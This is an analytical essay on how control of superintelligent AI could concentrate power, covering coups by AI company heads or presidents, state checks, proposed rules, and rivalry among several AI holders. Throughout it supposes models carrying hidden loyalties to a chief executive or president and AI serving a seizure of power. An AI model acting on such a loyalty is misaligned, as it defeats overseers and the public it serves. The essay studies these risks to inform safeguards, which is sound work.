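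Davidson and colleagues' remaining concern is that a few people could have exclusive access to the strongest AI. They cite an Epoch AI estimate that the largest AI company will have computing power of about 10^23 operations a second by 2030. Estimates for the human brain range from 10^13 to 10^17. If AI became as efficient as the brain, the company could therefore run between one million and ten billion copies of a top expert, and they think the upper end is more plausible. Even one million is about half the number of troops in the US armed forces, and one person might command all the copies. The copies could plan strategy, write propaganda and look for weaknesses in a constitution. They could also help a president judge which AI systems would stay loyal, or help a chief executive hide an AI system's loyalty from inspectors.

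### A company, a president, or both

The head of an AI company and the head of a government would start with very different advantages.

| Controller | Has from the start | Has to get past |
|---|---|---|
| Head of an AI company | The best AI, the chips to run it and the people who train it | The state's police, army and courts, as well as the company's own staff |
| Head of government | Soldiers, police, tax revenue and lawful authority | Courts, the legislature, officials who refuse, and the companies that own the AI |
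| Both together | All of the above | Courts, the legislature, officials and staff who refuse, and each other |

An alliance between the president and the chief executive of the leading AI company is dangerous because each would otherwise be one of the main checks on the other. The company would not have to fear that the state will shut it down, and the president would not have to worry that the company will refuse to help. But neither could easily trust the other. The president could have the chief executive arrested, and the chief executive could have given the president's AI a hidden loyalty.

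*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), a post for Forethought, estimates the probability of each of these routes. Overall, it gives about a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what their controllers intend.

Most of the risk involves a head of government. The two largest routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI, and a democratic head of government who works with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only the head of a company add up to about 8%, roughly a third of the total, mainly because the company has to overcome its own government, which can see the company becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it.

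On the autocratic route, the ruler already holds power at home, and American courts and whistleblowers could do nothing to stop him. The obstacle is the lead in AI and chips that the United States still had in late 2026. But measures that protect this lead can make the other large route, a seizure of power inside the United States, easier. If Washington moved all frontier research into one secret project to keep it from China, a president and a few executives would have exclusive access to the results. Davidson and colleagues advise governments not to centralise AI development unless they need to do so to reduce other risks.

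The figures have wide ranges, and nonplus says that they combine gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are also gut estimates. Such a model can be very sensitive to its inputs. If a route requires four independent things to happen and each has a 70% chance, the route has a 24% chance. At 60% each, the route's chance falls to 13%, and at 50% each, to 6%. Few people could say with confidence whether an input such as the chance of a general obeying an illegal order in 2035 is 50% or 70%.

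Even if the 23% figure is reliable, it is not the probability that step 2 is true. It leaves out controllers who could have taken over but chose not to, so it is too low as a measure of what a controller could do. The threshold of 25 people also allows for several rulers who divide the world between them. The chance that someone takes over just one country is presumably higher, because conquering your own country is easier than controlling everyone's future. Still, the reason for the low company figure is relevant to step 2. If a government can usually see and stop a company that is becoming too powerful, command of a superintelligence does not by itself free a company from every check.

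### Whether the state could stop a company

Porcaro (2026), in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, explains that the American government can legally take almost any private property, including a company's shares. The Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause requires it to pay "just compensation" but does not otherwise limit what it can take. In the simplest case, the government pays the market value of the shares. When Porcaro wrote in November, Anthropic was hoping for a valuation of $1.4 trillion, roughly a fifth of annual federal spending. Porcaro argues that the government might get the company for much less.

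A president may need Congress's approval to take over an AI company. In April 1952, President Truman ordered a takeover of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled in June that he had no authority to do so without Congress, and he returned the mills. The same ruling would hinder a president whether the aim was to stop a dangerous company or to use its AI for a coup.

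Stopping a company is more complicated when the state depends on it, as the case of SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, shows. Freedman (2026), in *Sovereignty for sale*, describes how Musk limited Ukraine's use of SpaceX's Starlink satellites for attacks on Russian territory, and later hampered Russian troops by blocking their access. The United States also relies on SpaceX, which carries out most of the world's orbital launches. Freedman still thinks the American government could force the company to comply in the last resort, through regulation or economic threats, and says that officials were trying this on Anthropic in March 2026. Galloway (2026), in *Nationalize SpaceX*, is much less confident, writing that the few men who control such technology "in reality answer to no one". The two accounts are compatible, because Freedman is describing powers that, in Galloway's account,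 the government has so far been unwilling to use. Galloway wants it to nationalise SpaceX, and treats nationalisation as a matter of degree, starting with the kind of regulation already applied to private utilities.

The state can also use force. A data centre is a large building with human guards and a connection to the power grid. Officials could cut off the electricity without a superintelligence of their own, and the company could do little to stop soldiers from entering until it had automated weapons or systems inside the army that were loyal to it. The company would also need a steady supply of new chips, although those it already had would keep working for years.

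A company could escape these checks if officials noticed too late. In the worked example of a three-month lead, the capability gap stayed at its widest for about nine months. Congress often takes longer than that to pass a law, and it cannot start until it learns of the problem. Officials might also hesitate because they depended on the company. If hospitals, banks and air defences all ran on its AI, switching off the data centres could do more immediate damage than leaving them on. In Cotra's account, the public might have to rely on Anthropic's Claude for protection against Claude itself. Officials who asked the same system whether its maker was becoming dangerous could not be sure of an honest answer.

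A company's board is a weaker check than the state. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* points out that corporate governance was not designed or tested to control political power. A chief executive might outwit the board or conspire with it. Partly for this reason, the paper tentatively favors having a government lead the first project to build artificial general intelligence.

Constitutional checks would apply to a government project, but the project would also put the AI under someone who already commanded an army. A reader of Cotra's essay thought some form of nationalisation was much more likely than a company overpowering the state. Nationalisation would stop the company but make the president the controller, and the executive branch might then decide what frontier models were trained to value and when companies could release them.

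### Courts and staff against a president

Truman gave back the steel mills because he accepted the Supreme Court's ruling. The Court has no soldiers, so it can stop a president only if the president, or enough of the officials below, will obey it. When people do the government's work, a president who ignores the Court cannot be sure how many of them will go along. If AI did that work and had been built to put the president's orders above the Court's, no one would carry out a judgment that the president rejected.

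Staff at AI companies can refuse as well, and a president who wanted a secretly modified model would need help from some of them, at least while people still train models. Their refusal may matter less than a soldier's, because the weights and chips would remain if they resigned, and other companies have people with similar skills. Whistleblowers can do more, if an authority is willing to act on what they report.

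The need for electricity and chips also constrains a president less than a company, because a government can direct grid operators and seize data centres. Allies that refused to recognise a coup could still cut off supplies of new chips from Taiwan and chipmaking machines from ASML, but the effect would be slow because the government would keep the chips it already controlled.

In the scenarios that Davidson and colleagues find most plausible, the person who eventually seizes power begins by seeking much less, and they do not assume that many leaders want to be dictators. A president might start by seeking a more efficient civil service and better security, which courts and voters could reasonably approve. By the time the president wanted something unlawful, the people who might have refused could already be gone.

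### What American rules require

On 29 September 2026, the heads of the largest AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Görgen (2026), in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*, notes that the commitment is only "morally binding". The accord recommends internal controls, leaves audits to the companies' own boards, and assigns no public authority to receive reports or impose penalties.

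The Accord now has deadlines. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. An auditor might well catch an engineer who had tampered with a model. An audit can restrain a chief executive only as far as the board that receives it is willing and able to act, and it offers no protection against the president who signed the Accord.

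Congress has not passed a general law on frontier AI. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, described three major proposals in early December, all of which would set up a regulator and let the government block dangerous models. One of them, the draft SAFE AI Act, would put government evaluators inside the companies. The evaluators could give officials the early warning they would need to stop a company, but they would also show the executive branch what the best systems could do.

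California requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. They must also send state officials summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from models used internally, and the law protects some employees who report such dangers. But the law defines a catastrophe by deaths, injuries and damage to property, so a chief executive's secret preparations for taking power might not count as a catastrophic risk.

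Ordinary criminal law forbids much of what a coup would involve, including bribery, hacking and the use of force against the government. These laws deter a controller who expects the coup to fail, but not one who expects it to succeed, because that controller will also expect to control the prosecutors.

### Selling the strongest model to everyone

Cotra proposes two legal requirements for AI companies. The first would require a company to offer for sale any model it uses internally. The government, rival companies and critics could then buy the same AI that the chief executive uses. As in the earlier example of a leader that sells its best model, a three-month lead would still amount to about three months of progress. In November 2026, the rule would have required Anthropic to offer for sale the internal model that was ahead of Fable 5.2.

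The rule would be least effective when progress was fastest. Suppose a company needs thirty days to test a new model before it can sell it safely. If research runs at ten times the old pace, the company gains ten months' worth of progress in that time. It could close the gap only by delaying its own use of the model, which Cotra's wording might require, or by skipping the tests.

A company that sells access to its model can still be more powerful than its customers. If it kept half of its chips and ten customers shared the rest equally, it could run ten times as many copies of the model as any one of them. If a law required it to sell access, it could comply by setting a price nobody would pay, so the law would also have to cover prices and computing power.

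A rule that forced companies to sell their models to anyone could be dangerous. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the general public because of its skill at hacking, and forced sales might have let criminals exploit software flaws before companies could fix them. A safer rule would require sales only to vetted buyers, such as government auditors and competing companies, but if officials chose the buyers, they could leave out their own critics. In July 2026 Eli Lehrer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, complained on Techdirt that the federal government was drifting towards rationing the most powerful AI to a few chosen users, by criteria that no outsider could see.

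The rule would also help close the gap between China and the United States if Chinese companies could buy the model or copy it by distillation. It would make a coup by an American company less likely but the autocratic route in the Forethought estimate more likely.

Cotra also considers keeping several companies level with one another. She objects that this would be hard to arrange and that a closer race would leave companies less time to make their AI safe. Assuming the AI is aligned greatly weakens the second objection but not the first.

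### AI that obeys the law

Cotra's other proposal would require companies to train their models to obey the law and not the company, with internal controls to stop the chief executive or anyone else from secretly changing this. Davidson and colleagues recommend something similar, and add that AIs doing research should refuse to help anyone bypass security or insert hidden loyalties. Under such a rule, the chief executive could still ask the AI to write software or design a drug, but it would refuse to help overthrow the government.

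This would directly address the danger from a company. It changes the controller, so the AI can remain perfectly obedient while its builder loses the ability to misuse it. Compliance would be hard to prove, because whoever can retrain a model can remove the rule, and a copy without the rule could sit on a server that no inspector had seen. Cotra therefore wants a third party to verify both of her requirements. The inspectors would need access to the training data and code, and probably AI from another developer to help examine them, since a model with a hidden loyalty could not be trusted to look for it in itself.

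A head of government is harder to restrain in this way, because governments make and interpret the law. In March 1933 the German parliament passed the Enabling Act, which allowed Hitler's cabinet to make laws without parliament. An AI trained to obey German law might then have served him, or it might have refused because the police had already arrested many of the deputies who would have voted against the act. The AI would have to decide whether the act was valid or ask someone else, and whoever decided would hold much of the power that the requirement to obey the law was meant to spread.

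Better rules could make the decision easier. Davidson and colleagues suggest that government AI should never serve partisan interests, that armies should buy AI from several providers, and that no single person should direct enough military AI to stage a coup. The last rule can be applied without interpreting a constitution. It resembles the ordinary practice of dividing an army among commanders who do not owe their positions to one another, except that software replaces some of the commanders. A determined president could try to abolish the rule, but would have to do so openly, while humans still held enough posts to object.

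### Giving Congress and the courts the same AI

Hadshar, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, discussed another proposal in an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi recorded in December 2025. The proposal would give several branches of government access to the best AI, so that the executive does not gain abilities that the others lack. With that access, a congressional committee could read every contract a department had signed, and judges could deal with thousands of urgent cases at once. The opposition could work out where a series of apparently harmless orders was leading.

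Congress might not need as much computing power as the executive. Checking a plan generally takes less work than making one, so a committee with a hundredth of the president's chips could still find many problems. But it would need chips the president could not switch off and a model from a supplier the president did not control. If all three branches bought their AI from one company, a hidden loyalty in that company's models could compromise the whole government.

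Voters could benefit too. Page (2026), in *AI and democracy*, imagines citizens using AI agents to check politicians' claims against the evidence and the politicians' earlier statements. People can do this now, but most lack the time and expertise.

All of this helps people find out what a controller is doing but doesn't give them a way to make the controller stop. Knowing may be enough if soldiers and officials are still human, because exposure gives them a reason to refuse orders while their refusal can still stop the controller. If machines have replaced them, Congress could have its own superintelligence and see a coup happening without being able to stop it. Equal access to superintelligence would then protect the country only if the army's AI also obeyed lawful orders from Congress and the courts.

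Nobody has tried these measures against a government with highly capable AI. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* counts only a few dozen people working on the problem. Davidson and colleagues admit that a powerful leader might remove many of the safeguards on the way to taking power, but think the safeguards could still reduce the risk substantially. Some, such as terms of service enforced by the software, would be hard for one person to remove. A leader who never saw a clear opportunity might never think of trying to take power. Since no politician or executive can be sure of winning, even the most powerful have a reason to want strong safeguards in place beforehand.

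### Power that nobody has to seize

The safeguards against coups would do less against a change that broke no law. Training a model to obey the law, for example, would give it no reason to refuse to help. In a scenario Hadshar described to 80,000 Hours, elections continue, and the candidate who offers the most generous material benefits wins. People are content because they are getting richer. Meanwhile, a small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and investment, and shapes what everyone else reads and believes.

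Voters are some check on this power as long as they can vote the government out. Kulveit and colleagues explain how they might lose that ability without anyone taking it from them. Companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion in favour of replacing more people with AI, which would make the companies richer still. AI might also give governments so much influence over culture that citizens would find it hard to organise. Elections would still be free, but voters would have less bargaining power at each one because fewer of them would be doing work that anyone needed.

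## Whether several holders of superintelligence would check one another

If rivals keep catching up as quickly as they did in 2026, a few companies or governments could command comparable superintelligences at the same time. Each would face others with equally good strategists, hackers and weapons designers, so none could count on winning a war. This would give the holders some protection from one another, but it might do little for people without a superintelligence.

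### Why people of similar power restrain one another

*AI, centralization, and the One Ring* (Cotton-Barratt, 2024) compares a single AI project able to take over the world to the ring in *The Lord of the Rings*, which gives its owner power over everyone else. Owen Cotton-Barratt suspects that a fair number of people would do terrible things with absolute power. He thinks most people behave reasonably well because they live among others who have about as much power as they do and whose cooperation they need, and that power corrupts mainly by removing this pressure to behave well.

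Cotton-Barratt thinks having several projects could remove quite a lot of the danger, though they might collude, and even three would leave power highly centralised. He deliberately makes only the case against centralisation. His explanation also suggests a limit to what several projects could achieve, because the pressure on holders comes from their need for other people. A few holders would feel pressure from one another, but much less from everyone else once AI did most of the work.

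OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a related argument in *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence* (Cheeky Pint, 2026), a podcast interview from late October. Parekh quotes him as preferring "a trillion AIs of slightly superhuman intelligence" to one vast mind, because society is robust when many people keep each other in check. But a trillion AIs would not restrain a controller they all obeyed, so the number of independent controllers matters more than the number of AIs.

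The forum post *Distinguishing ways AI can be “concentrated”* separates concentration in developing AI, in providing it as a service and in controlling it. One company could build every AI while millions of customers controlled them. A reader objected that the company could cut the customers off. If so, a customer would count as a holder only if it had its own copy of the model and its own chips, or a supplier that could not withdraw them.

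### What a rival could stop

A holder could use its AI to find flaws in its own software before a rival exploited them, to look for hidden factories in satellite images and to check its training runs for sabotage. If a rival attacked anyway, the holder could retaliate. Unlike in a world ruled by a single holder, a dissident might also find refuge abroad and a small country might find an ally.

Two crises in the autumn of 1956 show that rivalry between superpowers does not reliably protect weaker countries. Britain, France and Israel invaded Egypt. The United States feared losing Arab support to the Soviet Union, so it put financial pressure on Britain. The Soviet Union threatened force, and the invaders withdrew. In the same weeks, Soviet troops crushed an uprising in Hungary. The United States had far more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union but did not intervene, partly because it feared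 a wider war.

How well several holders would protect a population also depends on where they are. If three American companies had comparable systems, two of them could examine the third's models for hidden loyalties, and the government could switch suppliers. But a president with emergency powers might be able to command all three, which would then amount to one holder. A president could not command a holder in China, but that holder could do little about events inside the United States short of attacking the country.

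### The industrial powers and everyone else

Throughout the Industrial Revolution, several leading countries kept one another in check, and none conquered the world. Kokotajlo thinks any of the great powers of 1910 could have taken over all of Africa, Asia and South America if the others had not resisted.

Rivalry among the European powers protected few people in Africa. At a conference in Berlin in 1884 and 1885, the powers agreed on rules for claiming African territory, with no African ruler present. By 1914 they had taken nearly the whole continent. Their rivalry probably sped this up in places, because each government feared that another would get there first.

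Siam and Ethiopia were exceptions. Siam, now Thailand, stayed independent partly because Britain and France both wanted a buffer between their colonies, though it lost territory to both. Ethiopia obtained rifles from several European countries, including Italy, and defeated an Italian invasion in 1896. Outsiders could therefore benefit when the powers disagreed about them or competed to sell them weapons. The balance among the powers also broke down in 1914, when they began a war that killed millions of their people.

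Outsiders could be worse off among holders of superintelligence than colonial subjects were under empires. Colonial rulers needed local people to grow crops, pay taxes and serve as soldiers, which gave independence movements a way to resist. A holder with enough robots might want a country's minerals but have no use for its inhabitants. But a holder whose AI had made it rich at home might see less reason to conquer anyone.

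### Dividing the world by agreement

Rivals who cannot defeat one another may profit more by cooperating. Suppose two holders want influence over a group of smaller countries whose resources are worth 40 a year. If the holders compete, they have to bid against each other by offering better terms, and the countries might keep 30 while each holder gets 5. If the holders agree to split the countries evenly, each could get up to 20, because the countries would have nobody else to turn to.

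Such a deal is easiest between two holders, who have only one relationship to manage. Five holders have 10 relationships and ten have 45, and any holder could undercut the rest by offering outsiders slightly better terms.

The United States and China might reach a deal like this with fairly good motives. Suppose both governments take over their leading AI companies and conclude that superintelligence would let small groups design weapons capable of killing millions. Such systems get cheaper to train every year as methods improve, so the longer the governments wait, the more people they have to police. They might take joint control of the supply of AI chips and let other countries use only systems that refused to do dangerous work. People elsewhere could still get new medicines and cheap goods, but on terms that Washington and Beijing chose. *The perpetual technological cage* warns of something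 close to this.

The two countries have much of what they would need. According to Epoch AI, about 82% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to one or the other. Rivals have also worked together to limit a weapon before. The United States and the Soviet Union kept nuclear weapons aimed at each other, but both backed the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which most other countries gave up the option of having such weapons.

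However, a joint monopoly would need the cooperation of Taiwan, which supplies chips, and the Netherlands, which supplies the machines that make them, or some way to coerce them. The United States would also have to change its policy, because in late 2026 it was trying to keep advanced chips out of China.

### When one holder breaks away

Any agreement among holders would have to survive cheating. Suppose two of them agree to stop at the same level of AI, and one secretly resumes research at ten times the old, human-driven pace. If the other notices after two weeks, the cheater is ahead by about 5 months of progress at the old pace. If it takes three months to notice, the gap is 30 months, as in the earlier example, and it doesn't close when the honest holder resumes at the same speed. The faster AI could improve, the more often inspectors would have to check.

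On 30 November 2026 Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits. A company would have to show it had enough safeguards before its AI passed each threshold of capability relative to people (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The proposal leaves open who would check compliance and what would happen to a company that broke the rules. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, and says this came "at a real competitive cost". A company that restrained itself while others cheated would presumably be at a greater disadvantage.

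Altman and Brockman suggest measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Perplexity does not measure how many copies of the model a company could run, so a company could stay within the capability limit and still gain power over its rivals by buying more chips.

In October, Altman told OpenAI's staff about three ways the competition might end. The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*, the original report, describes them as proposals the industry has discussed for developing AI safely. The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* (2026) gives more detail. The table's last column is an inference about how each ending would affect the balance among holders.

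| Outcome | How it would work | Who would hold superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| An international agency | Inspectors enforce safety rules on all frontier developers, on the model of the International Atomic Energy Agency | Several holders, under inspection |
| The "Demis plan", after Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind | The main companies merge or pool their research in an international body that supplies models to member countries | One holder, which its members might be able to restrain |
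| The "Eliezer plan", after the AI safety theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky | The first company with self-improving AI uses its wealth to "melt everyone else's GPUs", the chips that AI runs on | One company, with no rival |

Altman favours the agency and said of the company that shuts out all others, "Obviously I think that one's terrible." Two people who knew what was said at the meeting told The Information that he hoped to settle on a direction within a year, but that he said OpenAI could not let itself fall behind in the meantime, according to 虎嗅网's *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径 并称OpenAI不能主动失去竞争优势* (2026), on a Chinese business site. If every company takes that view, none will slow down until somebody enforces an agreement or one of them wins.

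None of these outcomes has several holders restraining one another without outside help. This may only reflect which proposals people in the industry discuss. But the agency that Altman prefers would have trouble stopping a determined cheat. The International Atomic Energy Agency has inspectors but no army. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. An agency for AI could report that a holder was breaking away, but the other holders would have to stop it.

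A merger would remove both the race between companies and the check that each company provides on the others. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* considers merging only Western projects. Its best guess, which it calls very uncertain, is that centralising would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power.

### If defence is cheaper than attack

Whether rivals can protect themselves, or anyone else, depends heavily on how much strength an attack requires compared with a defence. Suppose that two holders each have 100 units of military strength, and that an attacker needs three times the defender's strength to win. Each holder is safe from the other if it keeps 34 units at home. A holder with a moderate lead, say 150 units, still could not defeat a rival that kept 51 at home.

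A country with only 10 units is much less safe. Either holder could conquer it with 30 and still have 70 at home, about twice what the holder needs to defend itself. If the other holder lent the small country 20 units, an attacker would need 90, which would leave only 10 at home and expose the attacker to its rival. The small country would be safe without this help only if attackers needed more than ten times a defender's strength.

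In this example, the two holders check each other completely, but both can still conquer their neighbours, much as the industrial powers did. If defence took few resources, it would also protect a ruler whom foreigners wanted to overthrow.

### If attack is cheaper than defence

If an attacker needed only a third of the defender's strength, either holder could overwhelm all 100 of the other's units with 34 of its own. If the victim could not strike back, whichever holder attacked first would win and be left with a monopoly, so each would have a strong motive to attack first.

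If the victim could still retaliate, as nuclear states can, neither holder would gain by attacking. This peace becomes more fragile as the number of holders grows. Suppose each has an independent 1% chance a year of launching a catastrophic attack, through malice, error or the theft of its system. The chance that at least one attacks is about 2% a year with two holders, almost 10% with ten and 63% with a hundred.

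Anyone who expects attack to be easy therefore has a serious reason to want a monopoly. Giving everyone AI for defence might not be enough, because an attacker needs only one weapon that defenders cannot stop. Somebody would then have to keep the most dangerous abilities from spreading at all, and would need more power than everyone they policed to do it. In *Introducing AI Futures*, OpenAI says that no actor, "or small set of actors", should be able to dominate the rest. It also objects to a world in which any individual can easily harm thousands or millions of people. If attack is easy enough, it may be impossible to meet both conditions.

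Ordinary people might fare better under a few holders with devastating weapons than this suggests. AI could make a comfortable life so cheap to provide that one sympathetic holder could support everyone, and that holder could threaten to retaliate if the others tried to stop it. But the others might doubt that it would risk its own destruction for people who could offer it nothing in return. Those people would also depend entirely on its goodwill, which is domination by Pettit's definition.

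The balance between attack and defence will probably differ between kinds of weapon and may change over time. In the Cheeky Pint interview, Altman said that AI was likely to reveal many more serious software flaws than even close observers expected. He added that the same tools might soon let people rebuild operating systems and other software from scratch, so an early advantage for attackers could pass to defenders. Defence against an engineered disease could take longer, because people would still have to make vaccines and protective equipment and distribute them to everyone.

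### What several holders leave of the premise

A controller could not dominate the world while several holders remained comparably powerful and could defend themselves or retaliate. One of them could become dominant if it pulled ahead of the others, or if it attacked first and its rivals could not respond. A joint American and Chinese monopoly would dominate everyone else, but each government would still have to worry about what the other might do.

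Holders of superintelligence in other countries only slightly weaken the claim that a controller could dominate its own society. A foreign holder would rarely risk war over how a rival treated its own citizens, and the threat from abroad could give a government an excuse for emergency powers. The best protection would be several independent holders inside the same country, provided the government could not command them all.

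Rule by a few becomes more likely if followers catch up with the leader, because it requires several holders of superintelligence. How badly everyone else fares under it depends on whether the holders have to compete for their support. The holders will have less reason to compete for it once machines can do people's work, unless other people still have votes, minerals or territory that the holders need.
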